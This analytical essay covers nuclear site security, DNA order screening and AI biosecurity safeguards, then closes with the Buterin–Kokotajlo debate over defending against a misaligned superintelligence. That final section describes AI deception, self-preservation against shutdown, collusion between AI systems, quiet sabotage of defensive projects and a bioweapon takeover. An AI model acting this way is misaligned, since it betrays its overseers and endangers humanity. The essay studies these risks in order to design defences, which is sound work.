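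Russia has meanwhile produced about 4,000 kilograms since 2023, according to SBS, which is more than half of what the American programme dealt with in 30 years. Measured by weight, the problem is getting worse. But if the risk of theft depends more on the number of sites than on the quantity at each, the removal from Venezuela may have reduced that risk by more than the Russian production raised it, provided Russia stores the new material at sites that already held some.

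The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, has had no access to the Iranian facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In November 2026, the agency still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has also not let inspectors see an enrichment plant that it declared in 2025.

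Security at the source is so attractive because people know what there is to protect and where it is. Outsiders no longer know this about Iran's uranium, so the agency might not find out if some went missing. Iran may know exactly where its stock is, and none of this is evidence that anyone has stolen material.

Iran is an extreme case of a common difficulty. Levi argues that fissile material is harder to guard than the gold at Fort Knox, which people sometimes propose as the standard, because the material is often in use or in transit and some countries had never made a full physical count of theirs. The gold hardly ever moves, and its owners know how much they have.

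### Paths into a site

Defenders of a single site face the same problem on a smaller scale, because there is usually more than one way in. Security engineers list the paths an intruder could take and estimate how likely the guards are to stop someone on each. A standard method is the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, or EASI. In *EASI* (1977), Harold Bennett of Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described the method as simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator.

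The method estimates the chance that guards reach the intruder before the theft or sabotage is complete. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, in JAEA (2014), divides this into three parts: a sensor has to detect the intruder, someone has to interpret the alarm correctly and pass it to the response force, and the force has to arrive in time. If these have chances of 90%, 95% and 80%, the chance of interruption is

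0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 68%.

The third figure comes from comparing how long the intruder still needs after the alarm with how long the guards need to respond. The intruder's time depends on the doors, walls and distances ahead.

An imaginary site has two paths to the nuclear material. After detection, an intruder on the first path still needs 240 seconds, and one on the second needs 400. The guards take 300 seconds to respond, so they arrive 60 seconds too late on the first path and 100 seconds early on the second.

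| Change | Time left on first path | Time left on second path | Response time | Guards arrive in time on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 s | 400 s | 300 s | Second path only |
| 90 seconds more delay on second path | 240 s | 490 s | 300 s | Second path only |
| 90 seconds more delay on first path | 330 s | 400 s | 300 s | Both paths |
| Response 70 seconds faster | 240 s | 400 s | 230 s | Both paths |

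Strengthening the second path changes nothing, because the guards already arrived in time there and an intruder can still use the first. Adding the same 90 seconds to the first path solves the problem. Sandia's later software for sites with several paths, *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, therefore searches for the paths where guards are least likely to interrupt an intruder, so that engineers know where to spend the money. A faster response also works, and it helps on every path, including any the engineers failed to list.

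In practice both times vary. If each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, upgrading the first path raises the chance that the guards arrive in time from 8% to 76%. The chance on the second path is 99%, so the first path is still weaker and should get the next improvement too.

Guards who arrive in time may also fail to stop the intruder, who may be better armed. The method is least useful against insiders, who can cover much of a path on legitimate business without setting off an alarm. In Bunn's example, thefts with an insider's help account for 45% of the risk, more than twice the share of thefts by outsiders alone.

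### Delay that nobody notices

Time before detection doesn't count in this calculation. If the engineers add the extra 90 seconds of delay in front of the first sensor, the intruder still has only 240 seconds of work left when the alarm sounds, and the guards still arrive a minute late. Moving the sensor outwards so that the alarm sounds 90 seconds earlier would help as much as putting the new barrier behind it.

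A second sensor deeper inside the site may add nothing either, because it may detect intruders too late for the guards to reach them in time. Suppose a sensor near the fence detects half of all intruders when they still need 400 seconds to finish, and another near the store detects 90% of the rest when they need 200 seconds. Together the sensors detect 95% of intruders, but guards who take 300 seconds to respond reach only the half detected near the fence in time.

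Delay is therefore valuable only if someone detects the attempt in time to stop it and has the means to do so. A wall that takes an hour to break through protects a site with guards ten minutes away, but if nobody is watching the site, the wall only delays the theft by an hour.

Mueller expects that building a weapon from stolen material would take months, perhaps more than a year, and would have to stay secret throughout. If the owners notice the theft on the first day, police and intelligence agencies can use that time to search, and border officials can use it to prepare. Owners who have never counted their stock may not notice that any is missing, which would leave the thieves as much time as they need.

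## Biological weapons: screened DNA orders and guarded AI models

Making a biological weapon takes know-how, materials and laboratory skill, and an attempt fails if any one of them is missing. Access to the first two is partly restricted. Many DNA suppliers screen their orders, which makes dangerous material harder to get, and some AI developers limit the information their models provide about dangerous biology. However, some suppliers don't screen orders, and anyone can download AI models that run outside their developers' control.

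Materials for biological weapons are harder to control than those for nuclear terrorism. Every nuclear route needs fissile material from a limited number of sites, whereas laboratories all over the world order synthetic DNA for ordinary research. Many biological routes involve ordering DNA, but not all do. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, cites the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall's point that people can also alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

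### Who checks the orders

According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a DNA supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. These checks are much less demanding than the proof of safety that critics of guaranteed safe AI thought a DNA synthesizer would need.

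The industry set up these checks itself. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, which they updated in 2017. The checks need upkeep. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that researchers found a flaw in the screening software in 2025, and that its makers fixed it before the finding became public.

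NTI, which also works on biological threats, puts the consortium's share of the world market at "an estimated 80%" and infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. This estimate is uncertain. The founders' announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, had already claimed that the original five companies held about 80% of worldwide capacity, rather than sales. It would be a coincidence if two different measures gave the same figure years apart. Some companies outside the consortium may also screen, and a share of sales is not the same as a share of orders.

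Even an accurate market share would be a poor guide to risk, because nearly all sales are to honest researchers. Suppose that five large companies have 80% of sales and 45 small ones share the rest. If only the five screen, someone who picks a company at random has a 90% chance of picking one that doesn't. The share of companies that screen matters more. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) includes screening by more than 80% of companies among the 2030 goals of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio.

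### What the law requires

Suppliers have limited reason to screen unless the law requires it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* explains that each supplier pays for its own screening, while all of society benefits. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, quotes the head of Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, as saying that most companies in the business are "good actors" but some are not.

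| Place | Position in late 2026 | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mandatory for buyers with federal life-science funding, in stages until October 2027; voluntary for everyone else | Bills in both chambers of Congress |
| European Union | No common duty, and national rules differ or don't exist | A proposed Biotech Act |
| Britain | Voluntary guidance | A legal duty, which ministers are considering |

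The American government first tied screening to research money in April 2024. ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that an executive order of May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

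Under the new policy, anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

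The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that also sells to buyers the policy covers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. The policy also depends on NIST, whose duties are subject to available funding, and a future administration can revise the policy. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen. NTI wants Congress to merge that bill with a House bill and cover every supplier, whoever the buyer is.

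A proposed EU law would require screening and reporting, including for desktop synthesis equipment, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The proposal, available from the Council of the EU, describes national rules as "divergent or absent". CFG's *Emerging biotech atlas part two* still called the law "proposed" in August 2026.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, applies to all users and suppliers operating in the country, but the government describes it as voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that one option would require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and to inform the authorities.

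American screening rules might spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. The incentive would be stronger if Congress extended the duty to screen to every sale in the United States. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. It warns that a rule confined to America would reduce the risk but still let buyers order from countries with laxer rules.

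### Machines that print DNA on site

A laboratory with a desktop synthesiser can make its own DNA without going through a supplier, so screening DNA orders doesn't catch what it makes. The American policy therefore requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, and lets them work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified.

Gronvall notes that the rule covers only new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins for machines already in use but doesn't require them to. If laboratories replaced a tenth of the remaining old machines every year, 35% would still be in use after ten years, and anyone with access to one could use it to avoid screening. Careful owners are also the most likely to accept an optional trade-in, and their machines were the least likely to be misused.

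### What 80% coverage is worth

If 80% of DNA suppliers screen orders and never miss a dangerous one, the risk at this step falls by 80% for buyers who pick one supplier at random and give up if refused. It doesn't fall at all for buyers who know which suppliers don't screen. If half of all buyers know and the other half choose at random, 60% get the DNA, so the risk falls by only 40%.

A buyer who doesn't know may also try again after a refusal. How often that works depends on what a refusal leads to. Suppose that the supplier reports every refused order and that each report has some chance of getting the buyer stopped. An order can then succeed, which happens 20% of the time, or be refused and get the buyer stopped, or be refused without consequences, in which case the buyer places another. The search ends only in success or in the buyer being stopped. If the chance that a refusal stops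 the buyer is *r*, the chance of eventual success is

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × *r*).

| Chance that a refusal stops the buyer | Buyer succeeds if 80% of suppliers screen | Buyer succeeds if 95% screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% | 34% |
| 25% | 50% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% | 5% |

If refusals have no consequences, a patient buyer always succeeds eventually, and raising coverage from 80% to 95% only makes the search longer. If one refusal in four stops the buyer, 80% coverage cuts the risk at this step by 50%, and 95% coverage cuts it by 83%. Reporting and wider coverage each make the other more valuable, because a buyer who meets more refusals is more likely to be stopped.

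Until recently, reporting was the weaker of the two. NSCEB (2024), an American commission on biotechnology, found no formal way for suppliers to alert officials to suspicious orders. Under the new policy, verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, but suppliers outside the policy are still not required to.

Records of DNA orders also help, even when a supplier fills an order it should have refused. The *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* argues that investigators could use these records to trace a threat to its source, and that people who know this are less likely to attempt an attack. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the letter in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Records may deter someone who hopes not to be caught, much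 as Levi argued that imperfect defences may discourage nuclear plots by groups that fear failure.

None of these measures affects a buyer who already knows which suppliers will let an order through. Another of the 2030 goals that Monrad and colleagues describe is therefore to make it hard for malicious buyers to tell which suppliers might do so. Governments have to balance this against the need to tell honest researchers where they may buy. Certifying good suppliers reveals less than naming bad ones, because a company without a certificate may still screen.

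### Guarded models and open substitutes

AI could make know-how easier to get. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Guarded models refuse some questions, and separate programs called classifiers look for dangerous requests.

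These safeguards don't apply to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. If such a model is nearly as good as a guarded one, users lose little by switching to it.

An informal comparison shows how little honest users can lose by switching to open-weight models. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), two guarded models and four leading open-weight ones received a harmless research question. One guarded model refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five answered, and an expert gave the two best open-weight answers 85%, compared with 75% for the guarded model that replied. One question marked by one grader is too little evidence to rank the models. But a safeguard that refuses ordinary questions pushes researchers towards unsupervised models, and it may not deny anything to people with bad intentions.

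How long safeguards delay misuse depends on how far open-weight models lag behind guarded ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated four to seven months, but only for hacking tasks. Neither figure is specific to biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter. Both are also averages across many tasks, so an open-weight model might catch up sooner on a particular dangerous ability.

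Suppose developers discover that a new guarded model could give dangerous help, and that a defence against people with such help takes six months to prepare. If an equally able open-weight model were available at once, society would be exposed for six months. If the open-weight model arrived four months later, the exposure would last two months, and if it arrived seven months later, there would be none. For a defence that takes two years, a four-month delay shortens the exposure only from 24 months to 20.

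Four months is long enough for developers to tell governments and DNA suppliers what the new model can do. In that time, NIST could test whether existing screening software is still good enough, the software's makers could update it, and health agencies could review their plans for detecting an unusual outbreak. Legislation takes much longer. The new American policy arrived 15 months after its deadline and will take almost another year to come fully into force. Work on slow defences therefore has to start before anyone has found a dangerous ability, and developers can allow more time for it by testing models long before release.

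A supplier's check on DNA orders works the same way whichever AI model the buyer consulted, which gives screening an advantage over safeguards in the models. ChinaTalk argues that such safeguards are a harder way to control China's more open AI industry, and proposes that American and Chinese officials discuss DNA screening in their AI talks. Omohundro argues for protecting targets instead of restricting models because that protection also works whichever model an attacker uses.

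### A laboratory trial

The benefit of AI safeguards depends on how much AI would help an attacker without them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance involving 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus.

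Half of the participants could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The team's main measure of success, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

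Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a true doubling of the success rate.

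Some other results suggest a modest benefit. When growing cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. After seeing the data, the team pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But participants with AI came to think it helped them less as the weeks went by, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

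These figures give a rough limit on what safeguards could have achieved in 2025. Even perfect safeguards on every model, including open-weight ones, can only remove the help that AI gives. If AI multiplies success at a task by 1.42, removing that help cuts success by 30%. At the top of the interval, the cut would be 62%, and at the bottom there would be no benefit to remove.

The trial has other limits. Most participants were undergraduates, whereas an attacker might have some training, skilled partners or more than eight weeks. But an attacker would first have to find a laboratory, which the trial provided. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps people who are already competent, and the AI models it used are now more than a year old.

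### What newer evidence adds

On a written test of laboratory problem-solving, experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to the Hindustan Times. Novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. So even on a written test, the novices did not make full use of what the models could do. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the newspaper that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

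Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the trial's conversations and notebooks to see how much these errors mattered. In one core task, participants had to make a correct plan before they could succeed at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having made one, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could work, which raises the success rate to 12 out of 29, or 41%. The practical work may therefore have been less of an obstacle than it had seemed, and bad advice more of one.

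Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. This suggests a new trial might find a larger benefit, but the finding is not a laboratory result. The 29 people with workable plans may also have been the most skilled in the laboratory, in which case 41% would be too high for the rest.

Practical judgement still seems difficult for current models. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), AI agents read the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects and had to choose the next experiment. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria. Short hints improved their choices, which suggests that the agents often had the knowledge but didn't apply it. The study is a company's preprint with only 20 tasks, and each agent attempted each task once. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports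 a similar gap in a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, where researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it with lab work.

This evidence makes it risky to rely on practical skill as a permanent barrier. The trial's main result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but part of the reason for that result no longer applies.

### Two defences on one chain

Suppose that someone has a 40% chance of getting the know-how, a 50% chance of getting the material and a 10% chance of having enough practical skill. If these chances are independent, the attempt succeeds

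0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 2.0%

of the time. DNA screening that halves the chance of getting the material lowers this to 1.0%. AI safeguards that halve the chance of getting the know-how would have the same effect. With both in place, the figure is 0.5%, because each defence halves whatever risk the other leaves. Two mediocre defences have removed three-quarters of the risk.

The result is different if both defences make the material harder to get. The person can get it from either of two sources, each with a 50% chance of success. One defence halves the chance for the first source, and the other halves it for the second.

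| Defences | On two steps of one chain | On two sources, person uses the better one | On two sources, person tries both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| One | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Both | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.75% |

The first defence doesn't affect someone who uses only the better source. If someone tries both sources, and the chances of success with each are independent, the first defence reduces the overall chance of success by only a sixth, and the two defences together reduce it by about 42%. Defenders with a limited budget may therefore do better to put a modest defence on each of several steps than to block the alternatives at one step one by one.

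AI safeguards act on a different step from DNA screening, so their effects multiply. But guarded and open-weight models are alternative sources of the same know-how. In the example, the risk is 0.5% until an equally good open-weight model appears. The chance of getting the know-how then returns to 40%, and the risk rises to 1.0%, the same as with screening alone.

The multiplication also assumes that both defences affect the same people. A model's refusal to answer doesn't hinder an expert who already knows how to make a weapon. Suppose that 90 novices each have a 1% chance of success and ten experts each have a 10% chance, for an expected 1.9 successes. Screening halves everyone's chances, and AI safeguards halve only the novices'. The expected number falls to 0.725, a cut of 62% instead of the 75% expected if both defences affected everyone. Experts account for more than two-thirds of the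 remaining risk.

Gronvall would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparations and other defences against future pandemics. These act after an outbreak has begun, so they can help however it started, even if it involved neither ordered DNA nor AI. If they halved the harm that outbreaks do, they would halve the expected harm from attacks by experts as well as novices, and from natural outbreaks.

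## Buterin and Kokotajlo on defending against a hostile superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Closing only some routes to catastrophe looks least useful against one, because it might succeed by any route left open. Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, argues that people could still defend themselves well enough to survive or deter an attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, thinks the defences would probably come too late. They disagree more about who would build the defences than about whether they could work.

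### The takeover in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a fictional scenario, in April 2025. It has two endings, and Buterin responds to the one in which humanity dies. In that ending, an American company, OpenBrain, keeps using an AI despite signs that it is misaligned, because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The AI designs a successor that serves its own goals, and this successor wins the government's trust with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, agree to replace themselves with a joint successor called Consensus-1. Robots and factories spread across the world. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills most people with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed, and its drones kill the survivors.

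In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, although the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He asks what would happen if the defenders had the new technology too.

### Stopping the disease

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its R0, the average number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody is protected. An outbreak shrinks if this number falls below 1. Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that tell people within hours to quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these give

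4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Buterin puts the total reduction in transmission at perhaps 10 to 20 times, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. His figures are illustrative, and small changes to them matter. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he imagined an engineered plague with an R0 of 18. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to exactly 1, the level at which an outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. But he expected in the same interview that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 2 or somewhat more. If that factor were 2 instead of 4, the total reduction would be 9-fold and each case would still lead to two others. After ten rounds of infection, there would be 1,024 new cases for every original one.

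The measures also lose much of their effect if only half the population has them. The table assumes that people with and without each measure mix evenly, and that having one measure doesn't make a person more likely to have another.

| Measure | Cut in transmission if everyone has it | Cut if half have it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Rapid tests and quarantine | 3 times | 1.5 times |
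| Stronger immunity | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| All three | 18 times | 2.9 times |

Half coverage with filters and lamps would leave the imagined plague with an R0 of about 6. Buterin expects much better coverage because the scenario's robots could install the equipment quickly. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and lamps in buildings.

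Buterin also proposes sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment, which would make it hard for a bioweapon to spread around the world unnoticed. He admits that his argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. He thinks neither could kill everyone as suddenly as the weapons in the scenario.

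### Securing software and resisting persuasion

Buterin expects software security to favour defenders in the long run, because developers could use AI to find flaws, or prove there are none, before releasing a program. In the short run, an attacker with sole access to such an AI would find many flaws. Some flaws would persist because human intentions are hard to specify, and others because companies wouldn't spend much on securing unimportant software. He thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive.

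The record of verified software only partly supports Buterin, since several faults came from specifications and from the code around the verified core. His chart of falling bug rates is also weak evidence, because it comes from a survey by an AI research tool. His better argument is that if the scenario's vast number of superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for critical systems, they would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a good reason to think such code is possible, but the AIs able to write it might not do so for us.

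Buterin wants people to defend themselves against AI persuasion by getting information from more varied sources and by running AI that is loyal to them on their own devices. He cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less capable AI to help them. Getting everyone to adopt this would be hard, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and key company staff.

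However, the AI in AI 2027 needs no unusual power to control minds, because it gives better and faster advice than any human lobbyist and officials already want to believe that it is safe. A tool that catches false statements might flag little in advice that is mostly true. The guardian would have to detect what the advice leaves out and persuade its owner to give up an assistant that has been useful for months.

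### Three conditions for a working defence

Buterin says the defences would protect more than a small community of enthusiasts only under three conditions. Physical security, including protection against disease and drones, must be run by local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable all their defences at once by hacking. It must also not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

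All three have to hold, so from the AI's side they are alternative ways to switch off the defence against disease. Suppose that this defence stops an attack 90% of the time when it is working, and that each condition independently has a 70% chance of holding. The overall chance of stopping the attack is then

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 31%.

Perfecting the defence against disease would raise this only to 34%, while securing the software so that the second condition holds 95% of the time would raise it to 42%. Verified software may therefore be worth more for keeping other defences running than for preventing cyberattacks as such.

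The conditions also affect one another. A government that trusts the AI's advice may let it run the police, and a hacked news service could persuade people that they don't need sensors. Buterin warns that governments might all depend on a single security company. If they did, an AI that took over the company's systems could defeat every country's defences at once.

### Deterring an AI that already has power

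Buterin argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position could be deterred from starting a biological war by a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail, though he doesn't expect people to win such a war outright. Whether this deters the AI depends on how much it has to lose and what it expects to gain by waiting.

Suppose the AI values complete control at 100, defeat at 0, and continuing to share the world with people at 60. It can attack now, attack in a year, or never attack. If it waits, there is a 10% chance that people discover its plans and shut it down first.

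| Situation | Attack now | Wait a year, then attack | Never attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences: 95% chance of success now, 99% in a year | 95 | 89 | 60 | Attack now |
| Defences fall behind: 50% now, 90% in a year | 50 | 81 | 60 | Wait, then attack |
| Defences keep pace: 50% now and in a year | 50 | 45 | 60 | Never attack |
| Defences keep pace, but the AI expects replacement within months | 50 | 5 | 5 | Attack now |

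AI 2027 resembles the second case. In late 2027, OpenBrain's AI could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gathers more power instead. Consensus-1 also delays its betrayal because more power improves its odds. Defences that make an early attack less likely to succeed would therefore delay it, and the AI would give up permanently only if the defences kept improving as fast as it did.

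In the last case, deterrence fails because the AI has little to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI facing shutdown may reasonably prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Such an AI would probably attack earlier and with fewer resources, so the defences would be more likely to stop it.

A partial failure must also seriously set the AI back. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it in comments. He accepts that events would probably be messier than in his scenario, more like a war than a single clean strike, but he expects the AI to win. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still face an army of robots from American and Chinese factories.

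In the same units, suppose that a first strike succeeds completely 30% of the time and otherwise starts a war, and that winning the war is worth only 80 because of the damage. If the AI wins 90% of such wars, attacking is worth

(0.30 × 100) + (0.70 × 0.90 × 80) = 80.

This is more than the 60 from peace, so even a 70% chance of partial failure doesn't deter the AI. If it would win only half of the wars, attacking is worth 58, slightly less than peace. Sensors and filters that save many lives in the first strike would deter the AI only if the survivors could then fight back effectively.

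### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo's main objection is that the defenders wouldn't have trustworthy AI. He imagines OpenBrain's AIs buying up or defeating their rivals during 2028, so the misaligned AIs planning the takeover also develop the new medicines and sensors. In this ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone in time, so a personal AI meant to guard someone against persuasion would be no safer than the AI trying to persuade them.

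The researcher Abram Demski makes a similar argument in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. If a defence threatened the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would use similar methods and data and could all make the same mistakes.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that such sabotage could expose the AI. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, the staff would have reason to suspect it and could train it to stop holding back. He admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make this much effort.

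If each act of sabotage has a 10% chance of discovery, an AI that has to sabotage five independent projects has a 41% chance of being caught, compared with 10% if it has to sabotage only one. Defences that all depend on one another are therefore easier to sabotage, as well as easier to attack. If each defence could work without the others, the AI would have to risk discovery more times.

Kokotajlo doubts that people would recognise sabotage. The AI could put money and publicity into many defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. He compares this to OpenAI's failure to adopt strong safeguards against its leaders gaining too much power. Some people find that failure suspicious, but too few agree on its significance to force a change.

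Lukas Finnveden answered that a few non-profits would have little effect on OpenAI, but that pressure from most of society and the American government would have a substantial effect. He thinks OpenBrain's influence over its own AIs would be more like the latter. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and wanted these defences. But detecting misalignment reduces the risk only if someone with authority acts on it, and in his scenario OpenBrain's leaders have already seen signs of misalignment and voted 6–4 to carry on.

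### Several AIs that might cooperate

Buterin concludes that no one should build a single dominant AI, even a well-intentioned one, because nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo also rejects the idea that building one is the only path forward, and wants countries to regulate the most advanced AI together. But he thinks safety depends on the most powerful AIs being trustworthy. Buterin would rather protect potential victims than hunt for attackers. Kokotajlo agrees where this is feasible, but notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone adequate body armour.

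Having several AIs would help only if the AIs didn't work together against people. Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs do this even though they have different goals. Davidson replies that people can also offer deals, and that only one AI has to betray the others. If five AIs each have an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 67%. If similar training makes them all reason alike, the chance may be only 20%.

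People would also need to make a believable offer. Finnveden doubts that people would promise an AI a large share of future resources. Davidson thinks an AI might accept less, and that human legal institutions would make a promise more credible. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, argues that people could not enforce any deal with a superintelligence. Davidson's proposal is more plausible for AIs only slightly more capable than humans, because people would have a better chance of checking what such an AI told them about other AIs.

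### How much a six-month lead matters

Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind the leading AI would lose to it. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that building trustworthy AI would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month gap would be fine, because both a takeover and the defences need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. If so, a single company with a trustworthy AI could protect others, and he gives this as a reason not to merge all AI projects into one.

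The gap matters more the faster the AIs' economies grow. In AI 2027, the new robot economy doubles in about a year or less. If the leader and the defender both double their factories every year, a six-month lead gives the leader 41% more factories. If they double every month, the same lead gives it 64 times as many. Buterin said in the 80,000 Hours interview that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, but accelerating growth keeps increasing the leader's advantage. Davidson's argument holds while construction is slow and weakens as robots learn to build more robots quickly.

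Defenders can also start before anyone has built a superintelligence. Buterin says his arguments are stronger if it arrives later than in the AI 2027 scenario, and Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines leave more time to develop and install defences. According to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the team considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI when it published the scenario, but its median forecast was later.

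The extra years help only if people use them. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He added that Covid-19 didn't lead governments to stop laboratories from making viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in new defences. Buterin's own experience supports this. He said in 2024 that some basic protections against pandemics would need at most about $5 billion in government money, yet governments were not paying for them.

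Advanced AI could arrive late and still progress rapidly. The AI Futures Project thinks many of the dynamics in its scenario with several competing AIs would be similar in 2030 or 2035, because the speed of AI progress at that point matters more than the date. A later date would help with defences that take ten years to install, but defences that only a near-superintelligent AI could invent would still have to be ready within the final months before superintelligence.

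Both men therefore favour slowing AI down. Buterin suggests a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, and says technology for securing hardware could also help countries verify it. Kokotajlo has since proposed delaying superintelligence under a plan called AI 2040: Plan A, which he discussed on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

### Routes that nobody has listed

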